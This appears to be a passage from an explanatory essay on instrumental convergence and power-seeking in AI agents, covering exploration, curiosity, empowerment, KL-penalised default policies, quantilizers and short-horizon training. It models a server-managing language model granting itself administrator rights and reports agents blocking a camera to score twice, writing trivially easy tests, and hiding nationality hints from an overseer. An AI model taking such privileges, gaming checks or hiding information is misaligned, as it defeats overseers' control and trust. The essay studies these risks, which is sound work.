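Turner and Tadepalli apply this distinction to the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a character searches a temple for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The character needs a key to leave the first room, and most of the temple lies beyond that room. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that rewards in the game are hundreds of steps apart even under ideal play, so an agent that acts at random is unlikely to find them.

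An agent that picks one of the screens it could be looking at after 1,000 steps, and then plays to see that screen, will almost certainly leave the first room, because the rest of the temple offers far more combinations of places, scores and items. For the same reason, an agent that maximises a reward for the final screen will leave the room under most reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli also analyse a learner that explores by acting at random, but only for its first move. The learner can go up, down, left or right, or jump, and each move has a fixed reward. Over 100 trials it usually makes the move that seems best so far, but with probability ε it tries one at random, a method called epsilon-greedy exploration. It then settles on the best move it has found. The probability that this is really the best move is at least

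1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰

or about 92% when ε is 0.1. Swapping the rewards of two moves therefore tends to change what the agent learns. As a result, at least four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead it to prefer one of the other four moves to "down" as lead it to prefer "down".

This tendency concerns moves, not their results, and the two can conflict. Suppose the character will die unless it goes down first. Most ways of rewarding moves would then lead the learner to choose moves that kill the character, whereas most ways of rewarding where the character ends up would favour going down.

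A learner can respond to rewards for distant results only if it sometimes reaches those results. DQN, an algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge in another team's experiments. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. If a developer rewards DQN for collecting items, it will learn the same behaviour whatever each item is worth, because it never collects any. No choice of item rewards can lead it out of the first room, so in this respect it is not retargetable.

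An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword, and a high enough reward for the sword could then get the algorithm to leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect that Go-Explore, a more powerful algorithm, could find much more of the temple, though they did not test it. As *Go-Explore* (2019) describes it, the algorithm records interestingly different states, returns to a promising one and explores from there. If the robot in the office example could return to the furthest point it had reached after making each wrong move, it would need only about 40 random moves to get out, plus the moves spent returning.

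*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore scored well above the human world record of 1.2 million points. Good exploration like this during training can increase convergence pressure later, because once a learner has found its way through a bottleneck, many different rewards can train it to go through again, even if it never acts at random after training.

But being good at exploring did not make the algorithm protect its character. One version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, because the game had no penalty for losing a life. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, and a software bug then kept it from reaching the next level. The researchers avoided the problem by ending each game at the first death.

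### Curiosity

Some agents explore because novelty itself earns them reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for failing to predict what would happen next. The agent sees an image x, takes an action a and then sees an image x′. A network reduces x′ to a list of features φ(x′), and another network f tries to predict that list. The agent's reward is the squared error of the prediction:

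r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

As the agent learns to predict what happens in a place, the reward for being there shrinks.

The researchers tested curiosity in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without rewarding the agents for the score. The curious agents still outscored agents that acted at random in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on the method used to produce the network's features. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, the curious agents learned to stay alive. Losing all their lives would have reset the bricks to a pattern they could already predict.

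This kind of self-preservation depends on what follows death. The researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so dying returned the agent to the beginning. They describe death as something "to be avoided only if it is boring". An agent that had learned everything about its current surroundings could have a reason to die if the restart offered something new. In Montezuma's Revenge, a related measure of novelty often rose sharply when the character lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy.

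That measure, from the other paper by Burda and colleagues, rewards an agent for reaching images unlike those it has seen before. With no reward for the score, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. They had to pick up keys because new rooms lay behind locked doors. Collecting keys was thus a convergent means for agents whose only aim was novelty, but they had no reason to keep handling objects once doing so became repetitive.

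The drive also brought agents close to danger. One trained agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull that could kill it. Agents explored fewer rooms when "game over" meant the end of all future reward. Burda and colleagues had expected this, because the prospect of losing all future novelty could make a curious player too cautious to attempt a difficult jump. Making death final may therefore strengthen self-preservation at the expense of exploration.

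Curiosity can help an agent pursue another goal or distract it from that goal. The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues tested agents in a nine-room maze with a reward only in the last room. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that switched to a random channel whenever the agent pressed a button. Learning became much slower because the unpredictable pictures were an endless source of curiosity reward, though some agents still eventually learned to reach the last room. A curious planner that preferred the television would have little use for the rest of the maze, but it would still have a reason to prevent people from unplugging the television.

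### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards control over what happens next. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, cite a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv for the idea. The empowerment of a state s over n steps is

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

where A is a sequence of n actions starting from s, and S′ is the state that follows. The mutual information I measures how much the choice of actions reveals about the resulting state, and the maximum is over all probability distributions for choosing the actions.

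If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent could be in after n steps. In the office kitchen, with three drinks one step away, the robot has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At the dock it can only stay off, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. Empowerment would also be 0 in the kitchen if the robot ended up at a random drink whatever it did. Unlike POWER, which averages over many reward functions, empowerment doesn't refer to rewards.

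An agent that always moves towards higher empowerment therefore seeks options directly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put such an agent in a simulated building where it used up energy at every step and died if it ran out. It looked five steps ahead and went back and forth between a food source and the middle of a room, from which it could reach many places. In another task, it had to balance a pole on a moving cart and kept it near upright, where small pushes have large and predictable effects. In both cases the agent preserved its options but made little use of them.

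### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose a different drive, the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for the variety of what it does and what happens to it. The agent maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The entropy H measures unpredictability. It is 0 if only one outcome is possible and ln k if k outcomes are equally likely. The first term covers the agent's choice of action and the second covers the next state. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

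A dead agent can do only one thing, so it gets 0 at every step. If β is 0, α is 1, γ is 0.99 and a living agent always has nine possible moves, moving at random earns it ln 9, or about 2.2, at each step, for a discounted total of about 220 if it never dies. If it is ten steps from starving, moving at random until it dies earns only about 21. Walking straight to food earns nothing for ten steps, but if one meal removed the danger for good, the agent could then move at random forever, for a discounted total of about 199. An agent that values only variety therefore has a strong reason to behave predictably when it is hungry.

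The simulated agents did much the same. In a building with four rooms and food in each, an agent that maximised occupancy visited every room, but when its energy was low it headed for food with little or no variation. A random walker died before it had seen much of the building. Another agent was rewarded for food and made occasional random moves, at a rate set so that it lived as long as the first agent. It spent most of its time near one source of food. Random moves at a fixed rate are therefore a poor model of all exploration, since an agent can vary its behaviour only when it is safe.

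In another simulation, a cat chased a variety-seeking agent and sometimes blocked its way to food. The agent learned to lead the cat around an obstacle and then get to the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. An agent rewarded only for being alive went clockwise up to 90% of the time. The variety-seeking agent had found more ways to get past a threat, which could make such an agent harder to stop.

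Seeking variety does not always favour survival. When β is above 0, the agent is drawn to places where its actions have unpredictable results, which could substantially shorten its life in the pole-balancing task. An agent with a higher discount factor spent less time in a room where its movements were random, because it could not count on getting food there. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot observe everything about their situation. These agents also switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and what they believe about their surroundings.

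Seeking variety also doesn't always lead an agent to control others. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave one agent a lever that opened and closed a fence around a pet. When only the variety of its own actions counted, the agent left the fence open about half the time. When the unpredictability of the next state counted equally, it left the fence open nearly all the time, because a roaming pet made the next state less predictable. This effect depends on the agent's objective including the pet's position.

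### Do these drives show that survival needs no goal?

These agents protected themselves without an external reward, but their self-preservation depends on how the reward for being alive compares with the reward for being dead. In the maximum occupancy principle, a living agent gets 0 or more at every step and a dead one gets exactly 0. Suppose the reward for choosing among k actions is H(A | s) − ln k instead of H(A | s). Moving at random now earns 0 at every step, the same as being dead, so the agent gains nothing by surviving. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that the best policy is then a random walk that ignores the risk of death. Ordinary rewards have a similar effect. According to the large-scale curiosity study, agents try to prolong a game if every step earns a positive reward and to end it quickly if every step earns a negative one.

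The agents that survived were also strongly goal-directed. Most of the agents that maximised occupancy had policies calculated from a complete model of their world, and they pursued variety as consistently as other agents pursue a goal such as getting coffee. Planning was not essential, because a simulated four-legged robot learned by trial and error to stay on its feet and to walk straight to food when it might starve, but its training still optimised it for variety. The random walker had no such objective, and it died early. The experiments therefore support adding variety and novelty to the list of goals that favour survival, but they do not show that an agent with no goal would protect itself.

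### Spontaneous behaviour in mice

Animals' movements are not simply random, even when they have no obvious goal. Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, recorded mice in a dark, empty arena with no task or reward. Software divided the mice's behaviour into 37 common "syllables", such as rearing up or turning, with a median length of 0.4 seconds. The researchers also measured dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, in the dorsolateral striatum. Overtrained rats that have lost this region remain sensitive to devaluation.

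Bursts of dopamine accompanied nearly every syllable and were about as large as those when a mouse ate an unexpected chocolate chip. If a syllable coincided with a large burst, the mouse used that syllable more over the next few minutes, and the order of its movements became less predictable for a few seconds.

To test whether dopamine caused these changes, the researchers used light to trigger its release whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. Use of that syllable increased and stayed higher after the stimulation ended, while use of other syllables did not change. Only some of the mice learned this way. The stimulation did not make a mouse start the movement, so dopamine seems to have affected the mouse's later behaviour rather than what it was doing at the time.

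"Spontaneous" here means that the mouse starts the behaviour without a task or a cue. Reinforcement shapes which movements it makes, and dopamine briefly adds some variability. A simulated Q-learning agent that treated dopamine as reward reproduced the mice's sequences best when dopamine both reinforced movements and added variability. The behaviour resembles model-free learning more than planning, though nobody tested whether the mice were pursuing an outcome.

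It is also unclear what the dopamine signals. Markowitz and colleagues suggest that it might reflect the brain's plans for movement, or surprise at an action or a sensation. They also consider that the brain might mistake random fluctuations for reward, but think this unlikely because the mice's behaviour changed in a characteristic way during each session.

If ordinary exploration works like this, an animal could gain power by accident and learn to seek it, as a model-free learner does. A mouse that happened to push open a gate and find food would push the gate more often. *From Spontaneous Ignitions to Sensorimotor Cell Assemblies via Dopamine* describes a simulated brain in which random noise triggers actions and reward strengthens the circuits that produced them. The rewarded circuits became active more often and for longer, although the model started with no goal.

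This route to power works best when the benefit follows soon after the action. According to *Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment*, it is unclear how animals identify which movement earned a reward when the reward is delayed and they do many other things in between. A mouse that opens a gate and finds food at once can connect the two more easily than one that opens a gate in the morning and escapes through it at night.

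## Default behaviour combined with a goal

If a default policy rarely seeks power, an agent whose goal only adjusts that policy will seek power less often than an agent guided by the goal alone. But a large enough reward can still make a power-gaining act likely, as long as the default policy has some chance of taking it. Language models are the main example, because developers often train them first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning that penalises departures from the original model.

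### The default-policy formula

Let π₀(a) be the probability that the default policy takes action a, which for a language model can be a whole response, and let r(a) be the reward for that action. Training with a penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, written KL(π‖π₀), which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty weight β sets how much reward the agent must gain to justify a given departure from the default. The best policy is

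π\*(a) = π₀(a) e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action's probability is its default probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β, rescaled.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(a) = β ln[π\*(a)/π₀(a)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for r(a) in the objective leaves

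J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimal policy.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a belief update in which the default is the starting belief and the reward is the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula applies whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check of the answer.

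### A one-in-a-million act

Suppose a language model manages a company's servers. By default, it gives itself administrator rights it does not need in one episode per million, and otherwise does an ordinary repair. Dividing the formula for one act by the formula for the other removes Z:

new odds = default odds × e^(difference in reward/β)

The table measures the reward advantage of taking the rights in penalty units, meaning multiples of β.

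| Advantage in penalty units | Probability of taking the rights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 5 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 13.8 | 50% |
| 20 | 99.8% |

The odds are even at 13.8 units because e^13.8 is about a million. At 5 units the act is still rare, occurring in about 150 of every million episodes. If the episodes were independent and one success gave the model a permanent advantage, the model would have an even chance of gaining that advantage within about 4,700 episodes.

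The probability of taking the rights depends heavily on the stakes. If every reward became five times as large and β stayed the same, an advantage of 5 units would become 25 and the model would almost always take them. A default policy therefore restrains an agent most in routine decisions, much as habit does in people who plan more when more is at stake. By contrast, a fixed response mixed in at a constant rate would be just as frequent at higher stakes.

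An agent is less likely to follow a long plan than a short one if every step is unusual for its default behaviour. A plan of 50 steps, each with a default probability of one in ten, needs an advantage of about 115 units to be as likely as the default's other behaviour. But if only the first step is unusual and the default would then continue the plan, the advantage only has to offset that step's low probability.

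### Imitation as a limit on retargeting

A default also changes how many goals favour power. Suppose the Pac-Man agent learned from players who ran into the ghost 98% of the time and ate each fruit 1% of the time. The table applies the formula to the six ways of assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. The middle columns give the probability of survival.

| β | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average | Goals that favour survival |
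|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 0 | 0.60 | 0.996 | 0.53 | 4 of 6 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 2 of 6 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 | None |

As β grows, the agent's choices depend less on its goal and the majority tendency disappears. In the limit, the agent only imitates, so a developer could retarget it by changing the demonstrations but not by changing the reward. As with a fixed response, the effect reverses if the default usually leads to survival.

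A uniform default gives each of the three outcomes the same probability. The formula then reduces to Boltzmann choice with temperature β, so average survival is two thirds at any β. The protection in the table therefore comes from the particular probabilities the default assigns to the outcomes.

### Habit as a default policy

Some theories of human habit use the same formula. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* (Lai and Gershman, 2024) treats a person's average behaviour across all situations as the default. Tailoring actions to each situation takes information, and people can process only a limited amount, so someone with little capacity tends to do the same thing everywhere. The best policy under that limit multiplies an action's overall frequency by the exponential of its value in the present situation.

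To test this, the researchers had 200 people learn online which of three keys to press for each picture. People's choices leaned towards the keys they pressed most often overall, and time pressure strengthened this bias. A standard reinforcement learning model also makes mistakes, but they would not favour keys that are often right for other pictures. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts* similarly measures the mental effort of a route by its KL divergence from the habits people formed in training, whereas most such models use a uniform default.

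The default can change with practice. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, simulated an agent with two neural networks. The control network seeks reward but incurs a penalty for departing from the default network. The default network learns to copy the control network while staying as simple as possible. They trained the agent to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often than the other. When they removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common place, because the default network had learned to ignore the cue.

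In another simulation, the agent first earned reward for an action and then got the reward whether or not it acted. The longer the first phase had lasted, the longer the agent kept performing the action in the second, as rats do. After a long first phase, the default network had copied the behaviour, so the control network incurred a penalty for changing it.

The same process could turn a calculated way of gaining power into a default. Suppose developers train the server model in several rounds, using the model from each round as the default for the next. If taking administrator rights has an advantage of 5 units in each round, its probability rises from one in a million to 0.015% after the first round, 2.2% after the second and 77% after the third. Three rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty weight.

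### Quantilizers

The default-policy formula puts no fixed limit on how much more likely a high-utility action can become. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which does set a limit. It ranks the actions in a default distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains. If q is 0.1 and the default is based on human behaviour, the quantilizer picks from the best tenth of the actions a person might have taken.

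The limit has a short proof, part of which appears in Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Let D(a) be the default probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer discards all but the top fraction q of the default's probability, then divides what remains by q so that it adds up to 1. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

for every action. Now let C(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that the designers never thought of. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and adding up over all actions gives

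Σ Q(a) C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) C(a)

so the expected cost is at most 1/q times the default's. If the server model were a quantilizer with q at 0.01, it would take the administrator rights at most once in 10,000 episodes, however much reward they brought. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep costs this low.

The limit applies to each choice separately, so a million choices could still include 100 cases of taking the rights. Quantilizing each step separately is less safe than quantilizing over whole plans. With q at 0.1, it could make a particular three-step plan 1,000 times as likely, compared with at most 10 times when quantilizing over whole plans. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

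A limit on harms also doesn't guarantee good results overall. Carey shows that this guarantee requires an upper limit on the benefits that the utility function leaves out. Without that limit, the default might look acceptable on average because rare, huge benefits offset its harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms without the benefits.

In Carey's experiments with a car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, quantilizers did better on the designer's real objective than agents that maximised a flawed reward. With the hopping robot, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One possible reason is that the tested quantilizers only approximated the ideal one from a limited set of demonstrations.

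As with the penalty, a uniform default removes the protection. Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes still tend towards power under most goals. The limit on expected harm still holds, but it doesn't prevent the quantilizer from avoiding shutdown. With a thousand alternatives to shutdown, the uniform default already avoids shutdown 99.9% of the time, so a limit of ten times that rate has no effect.

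### Power-seeking in the default

A human-like default also includes some power-seeking. People bargain, save money and avoid death, and a model that imitates human text also learns from accounts of fraud and conquest. If the default probability of a power-gaining act is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the advantage needed for even odds falls from 13.8 units to 6.9. A quantilizer with q at 0.001 could then take the act every time without exceeding its limit.

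One advantage of the default over a list of forbidden acts is that it covers strategies nobody has thought to forbid. For example, a common objection to satisficers is that they might build a maximiser to do the work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if such delegation would be bizarre by the standards of its default behaviour. This holds only while such delegation remains bizarre, and delegating work to AI agents is becoming ordinary.

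### How strong the penalty is in practice

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that all leading language models were trained with a KL penalty. Practice has since become more mixed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the dominant algorithm for training models to reason, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, includes the penalty. But it also cites work from 2025 that advocates dropping the penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) still describes adding the penalty as common.

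Even where developers use an explicit penalty, it often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the original, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). Cohen and colleagues had trouble finding a useful weight for the penalty. Once their agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything.

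A light penalty still affects which successful strategy a model uses. When a program grades each answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong, the formula multiplies the probability of every successful response by the same factor. As β approaches zero, the model's behaviour approaches what the default does when it succeeds. If a power-gaining act always succeeds and has a default probability of one in a million, its share of successes depends on how often ordinary responses succeed. It makes up about one in 100,000 successes if they succeed 10% of the time, but ten in eleven if they succeed only once in ten million attempts. The default therefore gives the least protection on tasks where ordinary responses almost never succeed.

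Without a penalty, all policies that always succeed receive the same reward, including one that takes the power-gaining act every time. Which policy the model learns then depends on its starting point and the training algorithm. Starting from an imitative model may still favour ordinary solutions, but the objective does not require them.

### When the default only imitates a trusted person

Cohen and colleagues identify a deeper problem, which remains even if the penalty is strong and the people being imitated never seek power. The penalty keeps the agent close to a model of those people, and that model always leaves some uncertainty about what they would refuse to do.

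Suppose a trusted clerk would never forge a signature, but the imitator, trained on limited evidence, gives forgery a probability of one in a million. An agent that forges 1% of the time has a KL divergence from the imitator of only about 0.08. Its divergence from the clerk is infinite, because the clerk's probability of forging is zero. Training leads the imitator to assign high probability to what the clerk usually does, but does not ensure that it assigns zero probability to what the clerk would never do.

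Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the clerk's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that fits the clerk's record, there is another that behaves identically until some new event happens and then maximises reward. No past data can tell the two apart. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the second program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the first one's weight, or about one in a million. An agent can therefore switch to maximising reward after the event for a total KL cost of about 13.9, however long it continues. (Real instructions would probably take more than 20 bits.)

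More data about the clerk helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty for switching grows extraordinarily slowly as this data accumulates.

They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. Their agent played a teacher, Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a fixed KL budget for each conversation instead of a penalty. With a budget of 20, it used much of the budget early on to establish a pattern of silence on both sides. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and continuing the silence used almost no more of the budget. With a budget of 10, the agent managed this only some of the time.

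With a divergence budget of 10, an agent can always do something that the default does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations go silent like this even that often. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same budget, so behaviour can change completely even under a limit on average divergence per word.

The experiment supports one step of the argument, that an agent can make a single early departure and then let the imitator continue the new pattern. But staying silent is not power-seeking, and the experiment does not show that plans for gaining power are as simple, which would have to be true for the theorem to apply to real models. Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to show the failure their theorem describes.

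The proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each act the lowest probability found in any plausible model of the trusted person. If one plausible model of the clerk gives forging signatures a probability of zero, so does the imitator, and no finite KL budget then allows forgery. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the person.

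Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The ideal version requires too much computation, and an agent tied so closely to human behaviour might lose some useful ability. It would also have to stop and ask whenever its plausible models disagreed too much, although Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that such requests become rare over time.

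## Weak, short-term and competing goals

An agent can plan well and still have little reason to seek power if its goal ends before the power would become useful, or if gaining the power would damage something else it values. Neither restraint holds if the agent can gain power quickly and with little damage to its other goals, and even minor goals can then add up to a strong reason to seek it.

### How long a goal has to last

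Suppose the office robot earns a reward of 1 per step. It could instead spend k steps gaining control of the building's supplies, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn m per step for good. With a discount factor of γ, carrying on as before is worth 1/(1 − γ) and gaining control is worth γᵏm/(1 − γ). Gaining control is therefore better only if

γᵏ × m > 1

If the preparation takes 10 steps and triples the reward, γ has to exceed about 0.896. For each length of preparation, the table gives the multiple of the present reward that m has to exceed.

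| γ | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.87 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1,024 | about 10¹⁵ |

Carlsmith points out that the time horizon a system needs depends on how fast it can get power and use it. An impatient robot ignores almost any slow route to power. But if it could triple its reward after one step of preparation instead of ten, it would prepare whenever its discount factor γ was above one third, so even a robot with γ at 0.5 would do so.

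A deadline has a similar effect. If the robot's task ends after T steps and it does not discount future rewards, preparing increases its total reward only if (T − k) × m > T. With ten steps of preparation and a tripled reward, the task has to last more than 15 steps. On a task of 100 steps, the robot would earn 270 by preparing and 100 otherwise.

Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI systems that plan over unlimited time, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to reward large-scale power-seeking. But some tasks, such as managing a retirement portfolio, last for years. A system could also acquire a long-term goal by accident, for example if it took "harmlessness" to include minimising harm in the distant future.

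A goal can also be weak because the agent may lose it, like the person who goes to fetch a watering can and forgets why. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of losing its goal at each step and does nothing for that goal afterwards. This has the same effect as multiplying γ by 0.9. A patient robot with a γ of 0.99 should then plan as if γ were 0.891, which is just too low to justify the ten steps of preparation.

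That calculation assumes that the robot allows for its own lapses. Otherwise, it will start preparing anyway and may give up halfway. But allowing for its lapses also gives the robot a reason to prevent them, perhaps by leaving itself a note.

Small rewards don't weaken instrumental convergence on their own, because dividing every reward by 100 doesn't change whether preparing is better than carrying on. The size of the rewards matters only if something else competes with them, such as a default policy or another goal.

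### Training for short horizons

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive many steps later, so it can teach a system to make long preparations. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method that removes this credit. Each action receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what follows. The system can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

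One of their tests resembles the case of the robot that disables its caretaker's remote control. An agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent can score twice by first blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that an agent with ordinary training cheated this way 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. An agent trained with the new method never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues also found that cheating became more likely when the training looked more steps ahead.

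The other two experiments used language models in two-step tasks. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which raised its measured score but produced worse programs than the new method did. In the other, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary under ordinary training, but not under the new method.

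These results depend on how the overseer judges each action. When the researchers let a fixed model finish the loan task and used the outcome as the overseer's estimate, the hidden hints returned. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera game with one that had learned from examples. In short trial runs, the best version produced no cheating, but this is little evidence of safety because the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

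Training over a short horizon does not guarantee an agent with short-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers give a model a "character", it may pursue long schemes that this training never rewarded. The method also doesn't prevent single-step schemes, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action. Nor can the system learn good plans that the overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems.

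### From useful power to catastrophic power

An agent with long-term goals may still limit how much power it seeks because it values other things. Thorstad argues that such an agent can find power useful (Goal Realization), and even pursue some of it (Goal Pursuit), without seeking enough to disempower humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).

A simple model supports him. Suppose x units of power are worth 10√x to an agent's main goal, and taking them costs cx by the standard of its other values, such as concern for the people who lose that power. The agent does best by stopping where one more unit would cost as much as it gains, which is at

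x = 25/c²

Suppose there are 10,000 units of power in the world. An agent with c = 1 takes 25 of them, and an agent with c = 0.1 takes 2,500. If c is 0.05 or less, the agent takes all 10,000.

The agent in this model holds back because it values something that taking power would damage. Having several values is not enough. An agent that wants only paperclips, staples and stamps has three goals, but its c is zero. The restraint also depends heavily on how much the agent cares about what would be damaged. Lowering c from 1 to 0.05 makes the agent take 400 times as much power.

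Thorstad accepts that some agents could give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or value another goal so highly that it outweighs everything else. He doubts that ordinary training errors would skew values that badly. When he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to speed up research by giving everyone tumours. The reply shows that a model can recognise competing values when asked about them directly, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do in the middle of a long task.

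Thorstad also makes a comparison with people. He says that most people find world domination unappealing, regardless of their poor chances of achieving it. But hardly anyone has had an easy opportunity, so it is difficult to know how much of their restraint comes from their values. Carlsmith observes that societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he would not trust any human with unlimited power.

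### What random desires favour

Thorstad's argument relies on agents having suitable values. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a perfectly rational agent if we knew nothing about its values. He models this ignorance by drawing the value of each possible outcome at random. In a single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases when the agent has more acts to choose from or faces a series of choices.

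One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with only one possible result has the value of that result, which may be very good or very bad. An act with four equally likely results has the average of their values, which varies half as much. The predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent picks the most predictable act 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%.

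The agent is also biased towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it will later choose between a and b, but will certainly choose a if it changes its desires now. If it keeps its desires, it can get whichever outcome it now prefers. If it changes them, it gets a with changed desires, which it may value differently from a with its desires unchanged. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

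The agent is also biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose ten prizes are each available on a different day, the agent can see them all in advance, and the game ends when it takes one. Taking the first prize is best only if it is better than the other nine, so the agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

A bias towards further choices does not always favour survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If its desires are random, it will probably play, because playing leads to more possible outcomes. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or becoming more intelligent. Greater intelligence might even leave more to chance, since the agent can't predict what its more intelligent self would choose. He also warns that an act can be more likely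 than any alternative and still be unlikely.

Partial goal-directedness can remove the biases towards keeping desires and having further choices, because both depend on the agent expecting to choose well later. Suppose the agent facing the ten prizes expects to pick one of the other nine at random if it waits. Waiting is then worth the average of those nine prizes instead of the best. Gallow's result for two acts implies that the agent is equally likely to take the first prize or wait, so its probability of waiting falls from 90% to 50%. Its probability of keeping its desires similarly falls from two thirds to a half.

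These changes happen only if the agent knows it is unreliable. An agent that wrongly expects to choose well later still waits 90% of the time, even if it then wastes the opportunity.

### Kinds of power that cannot be ranked

Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis that Gallow doubts. He measures power by the range of outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position allows everything that another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Some positions expand the range so that the agent can do slightly better whatever it wants. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose such a position, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

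Real choices usually involve giving up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict these choices unless we know more about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent can have one of two powers. A veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and splits the rest equally among the other nine.

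| Agent's goals | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
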